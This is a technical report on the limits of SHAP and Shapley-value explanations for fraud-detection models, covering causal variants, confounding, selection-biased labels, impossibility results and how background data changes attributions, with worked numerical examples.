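The order alone can change the attributions. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the user declares that one input precedes the other, the values become 0 for the earlier input and 1/2 for the later one, although neither input affects the other. In a fraud model that reacts to a mismatch between two events, the later event could likewise receive all the attribution.

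Frye and colleagues' test on a sequence shows a milder version of this. They trained a recurrent network to recognise epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps each. When the Shapley values were computed in time order, they fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten across the whole recording. Seizures usually last much longer than a second, so each recording is an arbitrary snapshot, and no part is systematically more informative than another. The early steps got the credit because they came first and already contained most of the information.

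The result is useful even without a causal interpretation. For each point in the recording, the researchers trained a separate model on the steps up to that point, and the accuracy of these models closely followed the running total of the time-ordered values. Such values would show a fraud team how much each event added to the information from earlier events, and so roughly when the bank could have known about the fraud. Because a history of 139 events has a single time order, these values also need only 140 coalitions, compared with $2^{139}$ for ordinary Shapley values.

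Heskes and colleagues prefer the order-respecting version of their causal values when the causes follow a clear order in time, since people tend to blame the root cause of a chain of events. They prefer the symmetric version when the order is in doubt, because it is less sensitive to mistakes in the order. Frye and colleagues advise users to have a domain expert verify any causal information before using it. To meet that standard, a timestamp would need an account of how the earlier event caused the later one.

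Reversing the order can also test for discrimination. In one simulation by Frye and colleagues, a college admitted more men than women only because women more often applied to the competitive department. Gender had a value of about zero once the department was known. In a second simulation, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and gender had a clearly nonzero value. A bank could use this test to check whether a client's age still affects its model's score once the client's payment habits are known, but it would first have to decide which habits may legitimately affect the score.

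### From the score to the fraud itself

Heskes's causal Shapley values still explain the model's output. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) instead define the value function on the real outcome, as $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. They treat the two definitions as the same, but the difference matters for fraud. In the example where thieves switch to remote control, the ban lowers the model's output $f$ but leaves the real outcome $Y$ unchanged.

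These values require a causal model that includes fraud, and hidden common causes can make them impossible to determine no matter how much data the bank has. Witter and colleagues prove that checking the effect of each feature separately is enough to know whether every coalition's value can be determined, so a model with 445 columns needs 445 checks instead of $2^{445}$. In the device example, the check would fail if no column recorded the takeover, unless the team had other reasons to rule out an effect of the device on theft.

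#### Confounding in the SHAP documentation

SHAP's own documentation includes a warning about causal interpretation, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, co-written by Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP with Lee. In it, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they could compare the SHAP values of an XGBoost model with the true effects.

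| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, higher prediction | None; running into bugs lowers renewal |
| Discount | Larger discount, lower prediction | Small and positive |
| Advertising spend | More spending, higher prediction | None |
| State of the economy | Better economy, higher prediction | Positive |

Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often. The sales team gives its largest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. Both patterns improve the model's renewal forecasts, but a company that treated them as causal would introduce bugs and abolish discounts to increase renewals. A bank that applies extra security checks to risky payments could make the same mistake. The checks will correlate with fraud, so a SHAP plot may seem to show that they cause it.

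For advertising, the confounders were in the data. Dillon and colleagues correct for them with double machine learning, which predicts both the spending and the renewals from the other features and then tests whether the unexplained parts are related. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, the same method wrongly estimated a large negative effect because the customers' need for the product was not in the data. A bank's analysis would fail in the same way if an account takeover was not recorded. Dillon and colleagues say that the only solution is some source of randomness, ideally an experiment. The bank could, for example, make a random half of customers wait a day before a newly enrolled phone can send large payments, and compare the two groups' losses.

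Adding columns to a model can create misleading patterns as well as remove them. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example in which the condition causes the measurement, just as an account takeover causes a new device to appear. A patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in a patient who ate nothing, but is normal after 100 grams. Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast appear to lower the chance of diabetes, although it does not.

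In a fraud model, a recent phone purchase could have the same role as the breakfast. It offers an innocent explanation for the new device and so lowers the score, but buying a phone doesn't protect an account. Martin and Haufe remove this effect by intervening on the other features, which again requires the causal graph.

#### Labels that depend on earlier scores

A fraud model learns from recorded fraud, and what gets recorded depends on which cases investigators check. Card investigators can check only a few transactions a day and choose the riskiest, according to *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018). Cardholders eventually report much of the fraud that investigators miss, but insurers get no such reports. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that a model may never learn the true pattern if insurers always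 investigate the claims with the highest scores.

Money laundering also has no cardholder to report it. Suppose 2% of transfers from new and familiar devices alike are money laundering. Investigators check half of the transfers from new devices and a tenth of the others, and the bank records every unchecked transfer as genuine. The recorded rates are then 1% for new devices and 0.2% for familiar ones. A model trained on these labels will score transfers from new devices about 1.6 higher in log-odds, and SHAP values will correctly reflect this, even though the difference comes entirely from which transfers the investigators chose to check.

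For payments, by contrast, *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a bank never verifies the cases its model classifies as fraud, whereas it eventually learns the truth about the rest. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests a control group of payments that the system approves whatever their score. The bank loses some money on them, but it learns what would have happened to the payments it normally blocks. This corrects the labels but doesn't show whether new devices cause theft, because the bank has randomised its own decisions and not the customers' devices.

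### A causal claim in a fraud study

Fraud researchers have also mistaken prediction for cause. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (April 2026) described how SHAP could help banks meet US guidance on model risk. They wrote that an ablation study had confirmed that the features SHAP identified were "causally consistent with fraud". Their evidence was that removing the top group of features lowered the AUROC by 0.0294.

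An ablation measures how much a model's performance drops without a feature, and the drop can be large even if the feature is a symptom of fraud rather than a cause. In the table of 10,000 payments, the device column alone gives an AUROC of 0.925. Without it, the AUROC falls to 0.5, which is chance level. That drop is more than fourteen times the one in the study, and it is the same whether a ban on new devices would stop 90 thefts or none. An ablation can also miss a real cause if another column carries the same information.

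In the next subsection of the same paper, Uddin concedes that SHAP gives no causal guarantees and advises institutions not to treat its outputs as causal explanations. In the later revision, the study of IEEE-CIS payments cited throughout this report, Uddin drops the compliance discussion and the causal wording. He calls the replacement scores "sensitivity proxies, not causal evidence", and says that the share of an alert attributed to the top ten columns is no evidence that those columns cause fraud.

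## The view that SHAP values cannot show how a model behaves

Uddin's phrase "sensitivity proxies" still implies that SHAP values show how the score would respond if an input changed. The most sceptical critics reject that claim too. They accept that the values add up to the score, but deny that anyone can infer the model's behaviour from the values, meaning the score it would give a slightly different payment.

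### Three models with the same SHAP values

Suppose a large amount ($A$) and a new device ($N$) are redundant evidence, so that either one raises the score as far as both together:

$$f = -4 + 6\max(A, N).$$

An ordinary payment scores −4, and an alert for a large payment from a new device scores 2, a fraud probability of 88.1%. Whichever of the two inputs is added first raises the score by 6 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a SHAP value of 3. But a large payment from a familiar device would also score 2, and so would a small payment from a new device.

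Two other models give this alert the same base value, score and SHAP values.

| Model | SHAP value of each input | Score if the device were familiar |
|---|---|---|
| $-4 + 6\max(A, N)$ | 3 | 2 |
| $-4 + 3A + 3N$ | 3 | −1 |
| $-4 + 6AN$ | 3 | −4 |

An analyst who sees SHAP values of 3 and 3 can't tell whether correcting the device entry would lower the score by 0, 3 or 6. The drop equals the device's contribution when it is added last, which the Shapley formula averages with its contribution when it is added first.

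A defender of SHAP can reply that removing inputs one at a time is misleading too. In the model with two redundant inputs, removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so both look useless, whereas SHAP shows that both carry evidence. This helps an analyst looking for leads, but not a customer who wants to know what would happen if the bank corrected one entry.

### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

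Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, raise mathematical and human objections. They see problems with both conditional SHAP, which needs a model of how the features are related, and marginal SHAP, which relies on implausible inputs.

Conditional values also depend on which columns count as players. In the earlier example, the coalition scores were −4, −3, −3 and 0, and the amount and the device each got 2. If we add an exact copy of the device column, the amount joins before both copies in only a third of the orders, so its SHAP value rises to 2.33 and the two device columns together get 1.67. Every real payment still gets the same score. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one column were a sensitive feature and the other a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could produce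 different figures.

They also question the linearity condition, which they call additivity. Without it, Shapley's formula is not the only rule that meets the other conditions. Another rule splits the total equally among all inputs that make any difference. The linearity condition suits models that add up separate terms, but it can produce uninformative values for other models. Suppose the score is $x_1x_2$, where the inputs are independent and average 0. A case with $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ scores 2. Fixing either input and averaging over the other gives a score of 0, so each input gets a SHAP value of 1. Yet raising $x_2$ by 1 would add 4 to the score, while raising $x_1$ by 1 would add only 0.5.

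Verdinelli and Wasserman similarly see no reason why importance should add up when features interact, and they question what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. They prefer to measure how much prediction error increases when a feature is left out of the model. This measure is easier to interpret, but it describes a whole population and can't explain a single alert.

#### What people want from an explanation

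People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP compares a payment's score with the base value, which may be a score that no payment has. If 90% of payments score −4 and 10% score 2, the base value is −3.4, and nobody would ask why an alert scored 2 rather than −3.4. A team can improve the comparison by using a typical payment as the background, but each SHAP value still averages over many coalitions of features.

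Kumar and colleagues also argue that people prefer necessary causes. In their example, a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. People would cite the temperature, because neither mutation is necessary. This objection is weaker than the others, because the Shapley formula also ranks the necessary cause first. For a beetle with both mutations, it gives the temperature two-thirds of the credit and each mutation one-sixth.

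Their example about taking action is more damaging. A model scores people by $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, and the average score is 0, so the SHAP value is 2. Raising $x$ would lower this person's score, which is already at its maximum, but the positive SHAP value might lead them to think it would help. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example where even the sign of the SHAP value depends on the background. The model is $x_1 - x_2^2$, and the person has $x_2 = 4$. The SHAP value of $x_2$ is −3 if the background values of $x_2$ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, and +12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. Raising $x_2$ lowers the score in both cases.

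A company may also accept a model for poor reasons. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork in which project managers called a model useful as soon as its most important features matched their intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use "a lot of complex math". If odd features are excused this way, no list of features can count against the model. Developers can deliberately build models whose SHAP values mislead, too.

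### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about such failures. Suppose a user sees the SHAP values for one case and must choose between two descriptions of the model nearby, such as "the score rises with the amount" and "the score falls with the amount". Specificity is the user's chance of being right when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the chance of being right when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the description. The theorem states that, for any rule the user applies to the SHAP values,

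$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the score and its background average. Second, if the model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's term. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

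The proof also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously within some neighbourhood of its value in the case, and that some background cases fall outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

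The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Let $g$ be the model's behaviour near the case's value $x$. The feature's SHAP value is then

$$\phi = g(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The average on the right depends partly on what the model does far from the case. We can keep $g$ fixed and give $\phi$ any value by changing the slope of the line outside the neighbourhood. If we choose the same $\phi$ for a rising $g$ and a falling $g$, we get two models that behave in opposite ways near the case but have the same SHAP value.

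For example, suppose two models both give a $900 payment a score of −1, and both average −3 on the background payments, which are mostly small. The amount's SHAP value is 2 in both models. Between $800 and $1,000, one model's score rises by 1 for every extra $100, and the other's falls by 1.

The theorem covers questions about whether raising a feature would raise the score, and whether small changes to the feature affect the score at all. It doesn't cover linear models, because anyone who knows a feature's value and average can recover its weight from the SHAP value. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work. The proof also doesn't cover yes-or-no inputs such as $N$, although the three models above show the same ambiguity.

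#### Is the worst case typical?

The best reply is that the theorem concerns the worst model in a rich class, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases, and found that for a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the SHAP value had the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image-based. For a sample of test cases, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were no better than guessing on the images.

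The test of direction put SHAP at a disadvantage because it predicted from the SHAP value alone whether raising a feature would raise the output. That rule fails even for a linear model with a positive weight, where a below-average value gets a negative SHAP value even though raising the feature would raise the score. Integrated gradients generally did better when its reference case had every feature at its minimum, which fits this explanation because no value could then lie below the reference. The other test, of whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, used only the size of the SHAP value, so its poor results are stronger evidence against SHAP.

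#### Rerunning the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then rerunning the model to answer it. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and a user wants to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$. Trying $n$ random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

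$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five reruns give a 92% chance of detection. The number of reruns needed rises steeply when features can vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% with ten features takes about 20,000 reruns.

Rerunning the model once with a yes-or-no entry flipped shows how correcting that entry would change the output. Changing each of the 445 columns in Uddin's model once would take 445 reruns, far fewer than KernelExplainer uses by default. However, changing one column at a time misses redundant evidence, and testing every pair would take nearly 100,000 more reruns. Changing one entry can also create an implausible input, as marginal SHAP does.

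### Credit for features that cannot change the prediction

Researchers who use formal logic to explain models make a different criticism. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. They argue that a feature's SHAP value should be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

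Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a counterexample with only two inputs. In a fraud setting, these could be whether the recipient is on a watch list and whether the device is new.

| Recipient on watch list | New device | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes (the alert) | 1 |

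Once the recipient is on the list, the score is 1 whatever the device, so the recipient is relevant and the device is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely in the background, the average score is 0.75 with no inputs kept, 1 with only the recipient kept, 1.25 with only the device kept, and 1 with both. The recipient contributes 0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0. The device contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

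*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with a limit on how fast their output can change as the inputs change. The cause resembles the one in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof. SHAP averages over inputs that have no bearing on the prediction being explained, such as payments to unlisted recipients, and changing the model's scores for those inputs changes the SHAP values.

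These counterexamples usually assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is far from true of payments. Suppose instead that 1% of recipients are on the list and 3% of devices are new, independently of each other. The recipient's SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.47, but the device's is 0.96, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first.

The definition of relevance matters more. Relevance here depends on what guarantees a score of exactly 1, whereas a fraud team usually cares whether the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0, a new device guarantees an alert even when the recipient is not on the list. Both features are then relevant, so crediting the device is no longer a mistake, but giving the recipient a SHAP value of zero still is.

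#### Changing the value function

The critics themselves don't blame Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, trace the problem to the value function and propose a new one:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if keeping } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the watch-list example, the recipient then gets 1 and the device gets 0. Irrelevant features always get 0 under this rule. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes a milder change that defines a coalition's value as the probability that the prediction stays the same.

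Unlike ordinary SHAP values, the corrected values don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and they add up to 1 instead of to the difference between the score and the base value. They can also be much harder to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that computing them is NP-hard for a family of logic circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

The critics' software, nuSHAP, reduces this computation by checking sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so its results depend on the sample. For example, if no other sampled payment has the same amount to the cent, the amount alone counts as sufficient, unless the user treats similar amounts as equal. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under nuSHAP and SHAP on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking). The scores averaged 0.84 for a decision tree on a simple flower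 dataset, but between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees on three larger datasets. The low scores show that the two rules measure different things, but not which one would help an analyst more.

Changing the value function doesn't solve the problem of redundant evidence either. Under the new rule, both inputs get one half in all three models from the start of this section, so you still can't tell from the values what correcting the device entry would do.

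### When SHAP values do carry information

A more recent reply is that the critics found a limit of short explanations in general, not a fault specific to SHAP. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models a user considers possible. The prediction for one case rules some of them out, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it narrows how the remaining models could classify a random sample of cases.

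By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients and counterfactual explanations are likewise uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the user knows that the function is suitably smooth. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with information about how simple or stable the model is.

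This is of limited help to fraud teams, because a single tree that computed the same function as a boosted model could be very deep. SHAP values can also count as "informative" without being enough to predict the effect of one change. Each of the three models with SHAP values of 3 and 3 can be written as a tree only two splits deep, so even someone who knew the depth couldn't make that prediction.

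SHAP values can support a firm conclusion about a model's behaviour when averaged over many suitable inputs. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that a feature with a small enough average SHAP value can be left out with little effect on the model's output. The proof requires the values to be computed and averaged over an artificial population in which the features are independent. An ordinary bar plot doesn't meet this condition, so a short bar doesn't guarantee that the feature can be safely left out. The result still contradicts the strongest form of the sceptical view, that SHAP values never reveal anything about a model's behaviour.

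### Counterfactuals and readable models

Suppose the bank raises an alert whenever the score is above 0, and a customer asks for a counterfactual, a change that would have let the payment through. In the model with redundant evidence, the alert clears only if the amount is smaller and the device is familiar. In the other two models, either change is enough. The customer couldn't learn this difference from the SHAP values of 3 and 3. Counterfactuals still don't distinguish $-4 + 3A + 3N$ from $-4 + 6AN$, because in both models either change alone brings the score below the threshold.

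Counterfactuals also have drawbacks. An alert can have several, and the software has to choose which to show. Ideally it finds the smallest change that reverses the decision, but Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods don't guarantee this. Some changes are impossible for the customer to make, and others would show a fraudster how to get a payment through. An analyst may gain little from learning that a smaller payment from a familiar device would have passed, because the analyst still has to decide whether this payment is fraudulent.

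The other alternative is a model that people can read directly. The model with redundant evidence is equivalent to a simple rule: a payment scores 2 if the amount is large or the device is new, and −4 otherwise. Anyone can use this rule to work out how one correction, or both, would change the score. Günther and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who called in 2019 for people to stop using after-the-fact explanations and described them as "misleading and often wrong".

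A readable model may fit the data less well. A GAM, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, can't represent redundant evidence. Fitted by least squares to the four combinations of $A$ and $N$, it would score an ordinary payment −2.5 instead of −4, a payment with one sign 0.5 instead of 2, and a payment with both signs 3.5 instead of 2. An interaction term would fix this, but a model with hundreds of them is no longer easy to read. A readable model of a customer's history would also need engineered columns to capture the order of events.

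A readable model also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when they should have, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

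## How background data and feature encoding change the answer

A SHAP value compares an alert with the background data, so changing the background changes the comparison even when the model and the alert stay the same. In the running example, the log-odds of fraud are $f = -4 + A + N + 2AN$, and a large payment from a new device scores 0. If the background is an ordinary payment, with $A = 0$ and $N = 0$, the amount and the device each get 2. If the background is instead a large payment from a familiar device, with $A = 1$ and $N = 0$, it scores −3. The amount then gets 0 because both payments are large, and the device gets 3 because changing it from familiar to new raises the score from −3 to 0.

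Both pairs of values are correct. The values 2 and 2 explain why the alert scored higher than an everyday payment, while 0 and 3 explain why it scored higher than a large payment from the customer's usual phone.

Changing the background can reverse a SHAP value's sign, even in a model that only adds up its inputs. In an example from *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 all get positive SHAP values against a background of zeros, but negative ones against 100 rows of numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 10.

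### Backgrounds a fraud team might use

Most backgrounds contain many payments. In *The Explanation Game: Explaining Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Values*, Merrick and Taly (2019) prove that the marginal SHAP values for such a background are the average of the values obtained by comparing the alert with each background payment separately. The running example has only four kinds of comparison. Comparing the alert with an ordinary payment attributes 2 to the amount and 2 to the device. The attributions are 0 and 3 for a large payment from a familiar device, 3 and 0 for a small payment from a new device, and 0 and 0 for a payment just like the alert.

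The table applies this to the 100 payments from the earlier example, of which 90 are ordinary, 6 are large, 3 come from a new device, and 1 is both large and from a new device. In this example, only the payment that is both is fraud, and the customer behind the alert made their last ten payments from a familiar device, eight of them large.

| Background | Base value | Amount | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
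| All 100 payments | −3.87 | 1.89 | 1.98 |
| The 99 legitimate payments | −3.91 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| One average payment | −3.88 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| Half legitimate, half fraud | −1.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The customer's last ten payments | −3.20 | 0.40 | 2.80 |

SHAP values explain why the alert stands out from the bank's overall traffic if the background data includes all payments, or from legitimate payments if it includes only those. Because fraud is rare, the two backgrounds give nearly the same values here.

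The choice of legitimate payments can matter more. Merrick and Taly explain a loan model's prediction of a 0.28 chance of default for an applicant the lender would reject. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00 when the applicant was compared with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when compared with only accepted applicants. The applicant presumably wants to know what set them apart from people who got a loan, and including rejected applicants in the background hid part of the answer. For a blocked payment, the equivalent background is payments that the bank let through.

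Using one average payment as the background gives almost the same values here as using all 100 payments, but it is an odd baseline for an alert because it is 7% large and its device is 4% new, which no real payment can be. With TimeSHAP's average events, the attributions explain why this customer's history scored higher than one that repeats the same average event.

Using the customer's own past as the background comes closest to answering the question an investigator would ask. This customer often makes large payments, so the amount gets little credit and the new device gets most of it. But a new customer has no past to use, and an existing customer's past may already include activity from a takeover. In Bento and colleagues' history of 286 events, the takeover began four events before the payment being scored. If the team had included the two payments just before the scored payment in the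 background, the thief's behaviour would have counted as normal for the customer.

#### Balanced backgrounds

A team that wants more fraud in the background data may resample it until half the cases are fraud. This halves both values in the table, because half the comparisons are now with payments just like the alert. The question becomes why the alert scored higher than an equal mix of fraud and honest payments, which few analysts or customers would think to ask.

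In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) nevertheless recommend balancing. They used DeepSHAP to explain a neural network that predicted deaths in hospital, where 8.8% of patients died. With the same death rate in the background data, they marked 14 dots in the beeswarm plot that contradicted the general pattern, such as an old patient whose age seemed to lower the risk. When deaths made up half of the background, 11 of the 14 disappeared. They treat the odd dots mainly as noise, and suspect that an unbalanced background causes SHAP values to be overestimated for patients who died.

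That reading is doubtful because, in the running example, 1.91 and 2.00 are not overestimates of 0.95 and 1.00. The two pairs measure different quantities. Liu and colleagues also balanced the patients they were explaining, and two more odd dots disappeared from the plot. A patient's SHAP values don't depend on which other patients are plotted, so the smaller sample probably left those two out. Better evidence for balancing comes from models they trained on only the top-ranked variables. These models predicted deaths better when the ranking came from balanced data, which supports balancing as a way to select variables but doesn't show that the SHAP values describe the original model more accurately.

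Uddin cites a warning by Zafar and Wu about SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic frauds by blending real ones. If a team applies it before separating training from test data, the synthetic cases distort the background. A team that trains on resampled data can also end up with a balanced background without choosing one, because path-dependent TreeSHAP takes its background from the training counts stored in the trees.

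#### Evidence from card payments

*Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) compares explanations of one fraudulent payment in the IEEE-CIS data under several models, once with only genuine payments as the background and once with only frauds. The explanations stayed fairly consistent between the two backgrounds for naive Bayes, logistic regression and a single decision tree, but changed more for random forests, boosted trees and a neural network. For an isolation forest, which looks for unusual payments without using fraud labels, the top features stayed mostly the same but changed order.

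We can't tell from one payment how often this happens, but the sensitive models include the boosted trees that fraud teams use most. Psychoula and colleagues point out that people who explain image models can use an all-black picture as a neutral reference, but fraud detection has no universal equivalent. An all-fraud background is still useful for showing how an alert differs from the frauds the bank already knows. In the running example, it would give both inputs an attribution of 0.

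#### Similar customers

The background data can also be a group of similar customers, which is narrower than the whole population but broader than one customer's past. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of death within fifteen years for a 74-year-old man. With the general population as the background, his age and sex had large attributions. When the background was other older men, sex had no attribution, age had a smaller one, and physical activity had a much larger one, because he was active for his age. They suggest forming such groups by clustering people on traits they can't change, such as age and sex. Using a group of similar people may also reduce the number of implausible inputs.

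SHAP gives a feature little credit when everyone in the background data has the same value for it as the customer being explained. If a bank compares an 80-year-old customer only with other 80-year-olds, age will look harmless even in a model that gives every older customer a higher score. That may suit an analyst reviewing one payment, but an auditor looking for age discrimination would miss the problem. Laberge and colleagues have shown that a company could deliberately sample a background that makes a protected feature look unimportant.

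*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) calls the usual choice of background data "arbitrary" and says that Shapley values can't be usefully interpreted without access to that data. An alert report that includes SHAP values should therefore list the payments used for comparison and their dates.

### When the background gets old

Teams often save a background dataset when they train a model and keep using it. Suppose that a year later, many customers have replaced their phones. Of 100 current payments, 72 are ordinary, 6 are large, 21 come from a new device, and 1 is both large and from a new device. For the same alert and model, the SHAP values computed against current payments are 2.07 for the amount and 1.62 for the device. With the saved background, they are still 1.89 and 1.98, so the device ranks first even though the amount now sets the payment further apart from current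 ones.

The old values remain a correct comparison with last year's payments, but an analyst will probably read them as a comparison with today's. A simple check is to compare the base value with the model's average score on recent payments. Here the base value is −3.87 and the current average is −3.69. Matching averages don't prove that the background is still suitable, since two changes can cancel out.

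A fixed background is better for tracking a model over time, because any change in the attributions must then come from the payments or the model. Even then, a serious change in the data can be hard to see. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on health surveys from 1999 to 2008, then converted people's weights in the 2011 to 2014 surveys from kilograms to pounds. The SHAP values for the later surveys kept the same general shape as in training. Explaining the model's error instead of its prediction revealed the problem among people who had died, but not clearly among those who had survived.

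### Variation between runs

The population of background payments defines what the SHAP values measure. Most software uses a random sample of that population, so the values vary from sample to sample. Unlike the differences in the table above, this variation is sampling error, and using more rows reduces it.

In the running example, the true SHAP values with all payments as the background are 1.89 for the amount and 1.98 for the device. If a team instead draws a background of 100 random rows from a large population with the same mix, about 12% of draws wrongly rank the amount above the device. With 1,000 rows, fewer than 0.1% do. When fraud is rare, small backgrounds can also differ in whether they include any. In the synthetic card payments with a fraud rate of 0.12%, about 89% of random samples of 100 contain no fraud.

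Because a marginal SHAP value is an average over background rows, Merrick and Taly can attach a confidence interval to it. If $s$ is the standard deviation of an input's values across comparisons with $R$ rows, the 95% interval is

$$\bar\phi \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

Halving the width of the interval therefore takes four times as many rows. For a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour, 100 random rows gave the hour of day a SHAP value of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. The full test set gave 3, with an interval from 0 to about 5. The hour had the largest value of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, but positive and negative values cancelled, so the average of 3 is easy to misread. A team can find such cases by plotting the values from the individual comparisons before averaging them.

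#### Repeated runs on credit and medical data

Hwang and colleagues measured how much this matters by explaining the same cases five times with a fixed model and comparing all ten pairs of runs. For each run they drew 100 background rows, the sample size that SHAP's tutorials commonly use. Two of their datasets are about credit, one is about income and one is about diabetes, but none is about fraud. The results below are for a transformer that reads tabular data, explained with KernelSHAP.

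| Data | Rows | Columns | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Two top-three lists count as different only if they contain different features, regardless of order. Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the two lists of SHAP values, and the overlap between the full rankings, giving more weight to the top ranks. They compared each measure with the disagreement expected from a random model of moderate variation. The straight-line distance almost never exceeded that level, so a team monitoring only this measure would have judged the explanations stable. But the rankings changed, probably because many features had similar SHAP values and a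 small shift was enough to swap them.

Of the four datasets, Give Me Some Credit is the most like fraud data, because only 6.7% of its borrowers fall seriously behind on payments. It also has few enough columns, ten, for KernelSHAP to score every coalition, so the variation comes from the choice of background rows. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs whose top three features differed from 49% to 19%. For the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows removed the variation. For German Credit, some variation remained even with the full training set, because the data has 16 columns and KernelSHAP had to sample coalitions.

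Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. For one applicant, whom the model gave a 94% chance of being a bad credit risk, no two of the five runs had the same top three features, and the amount of credit ranked anywhere from first to sixth. Hwang and colleagues therefore suggest reporting how often each feature reaches the top three over several runs. This applicant had no features that reached it in at least four of the five runs, while the median applicant in that dataset had three.

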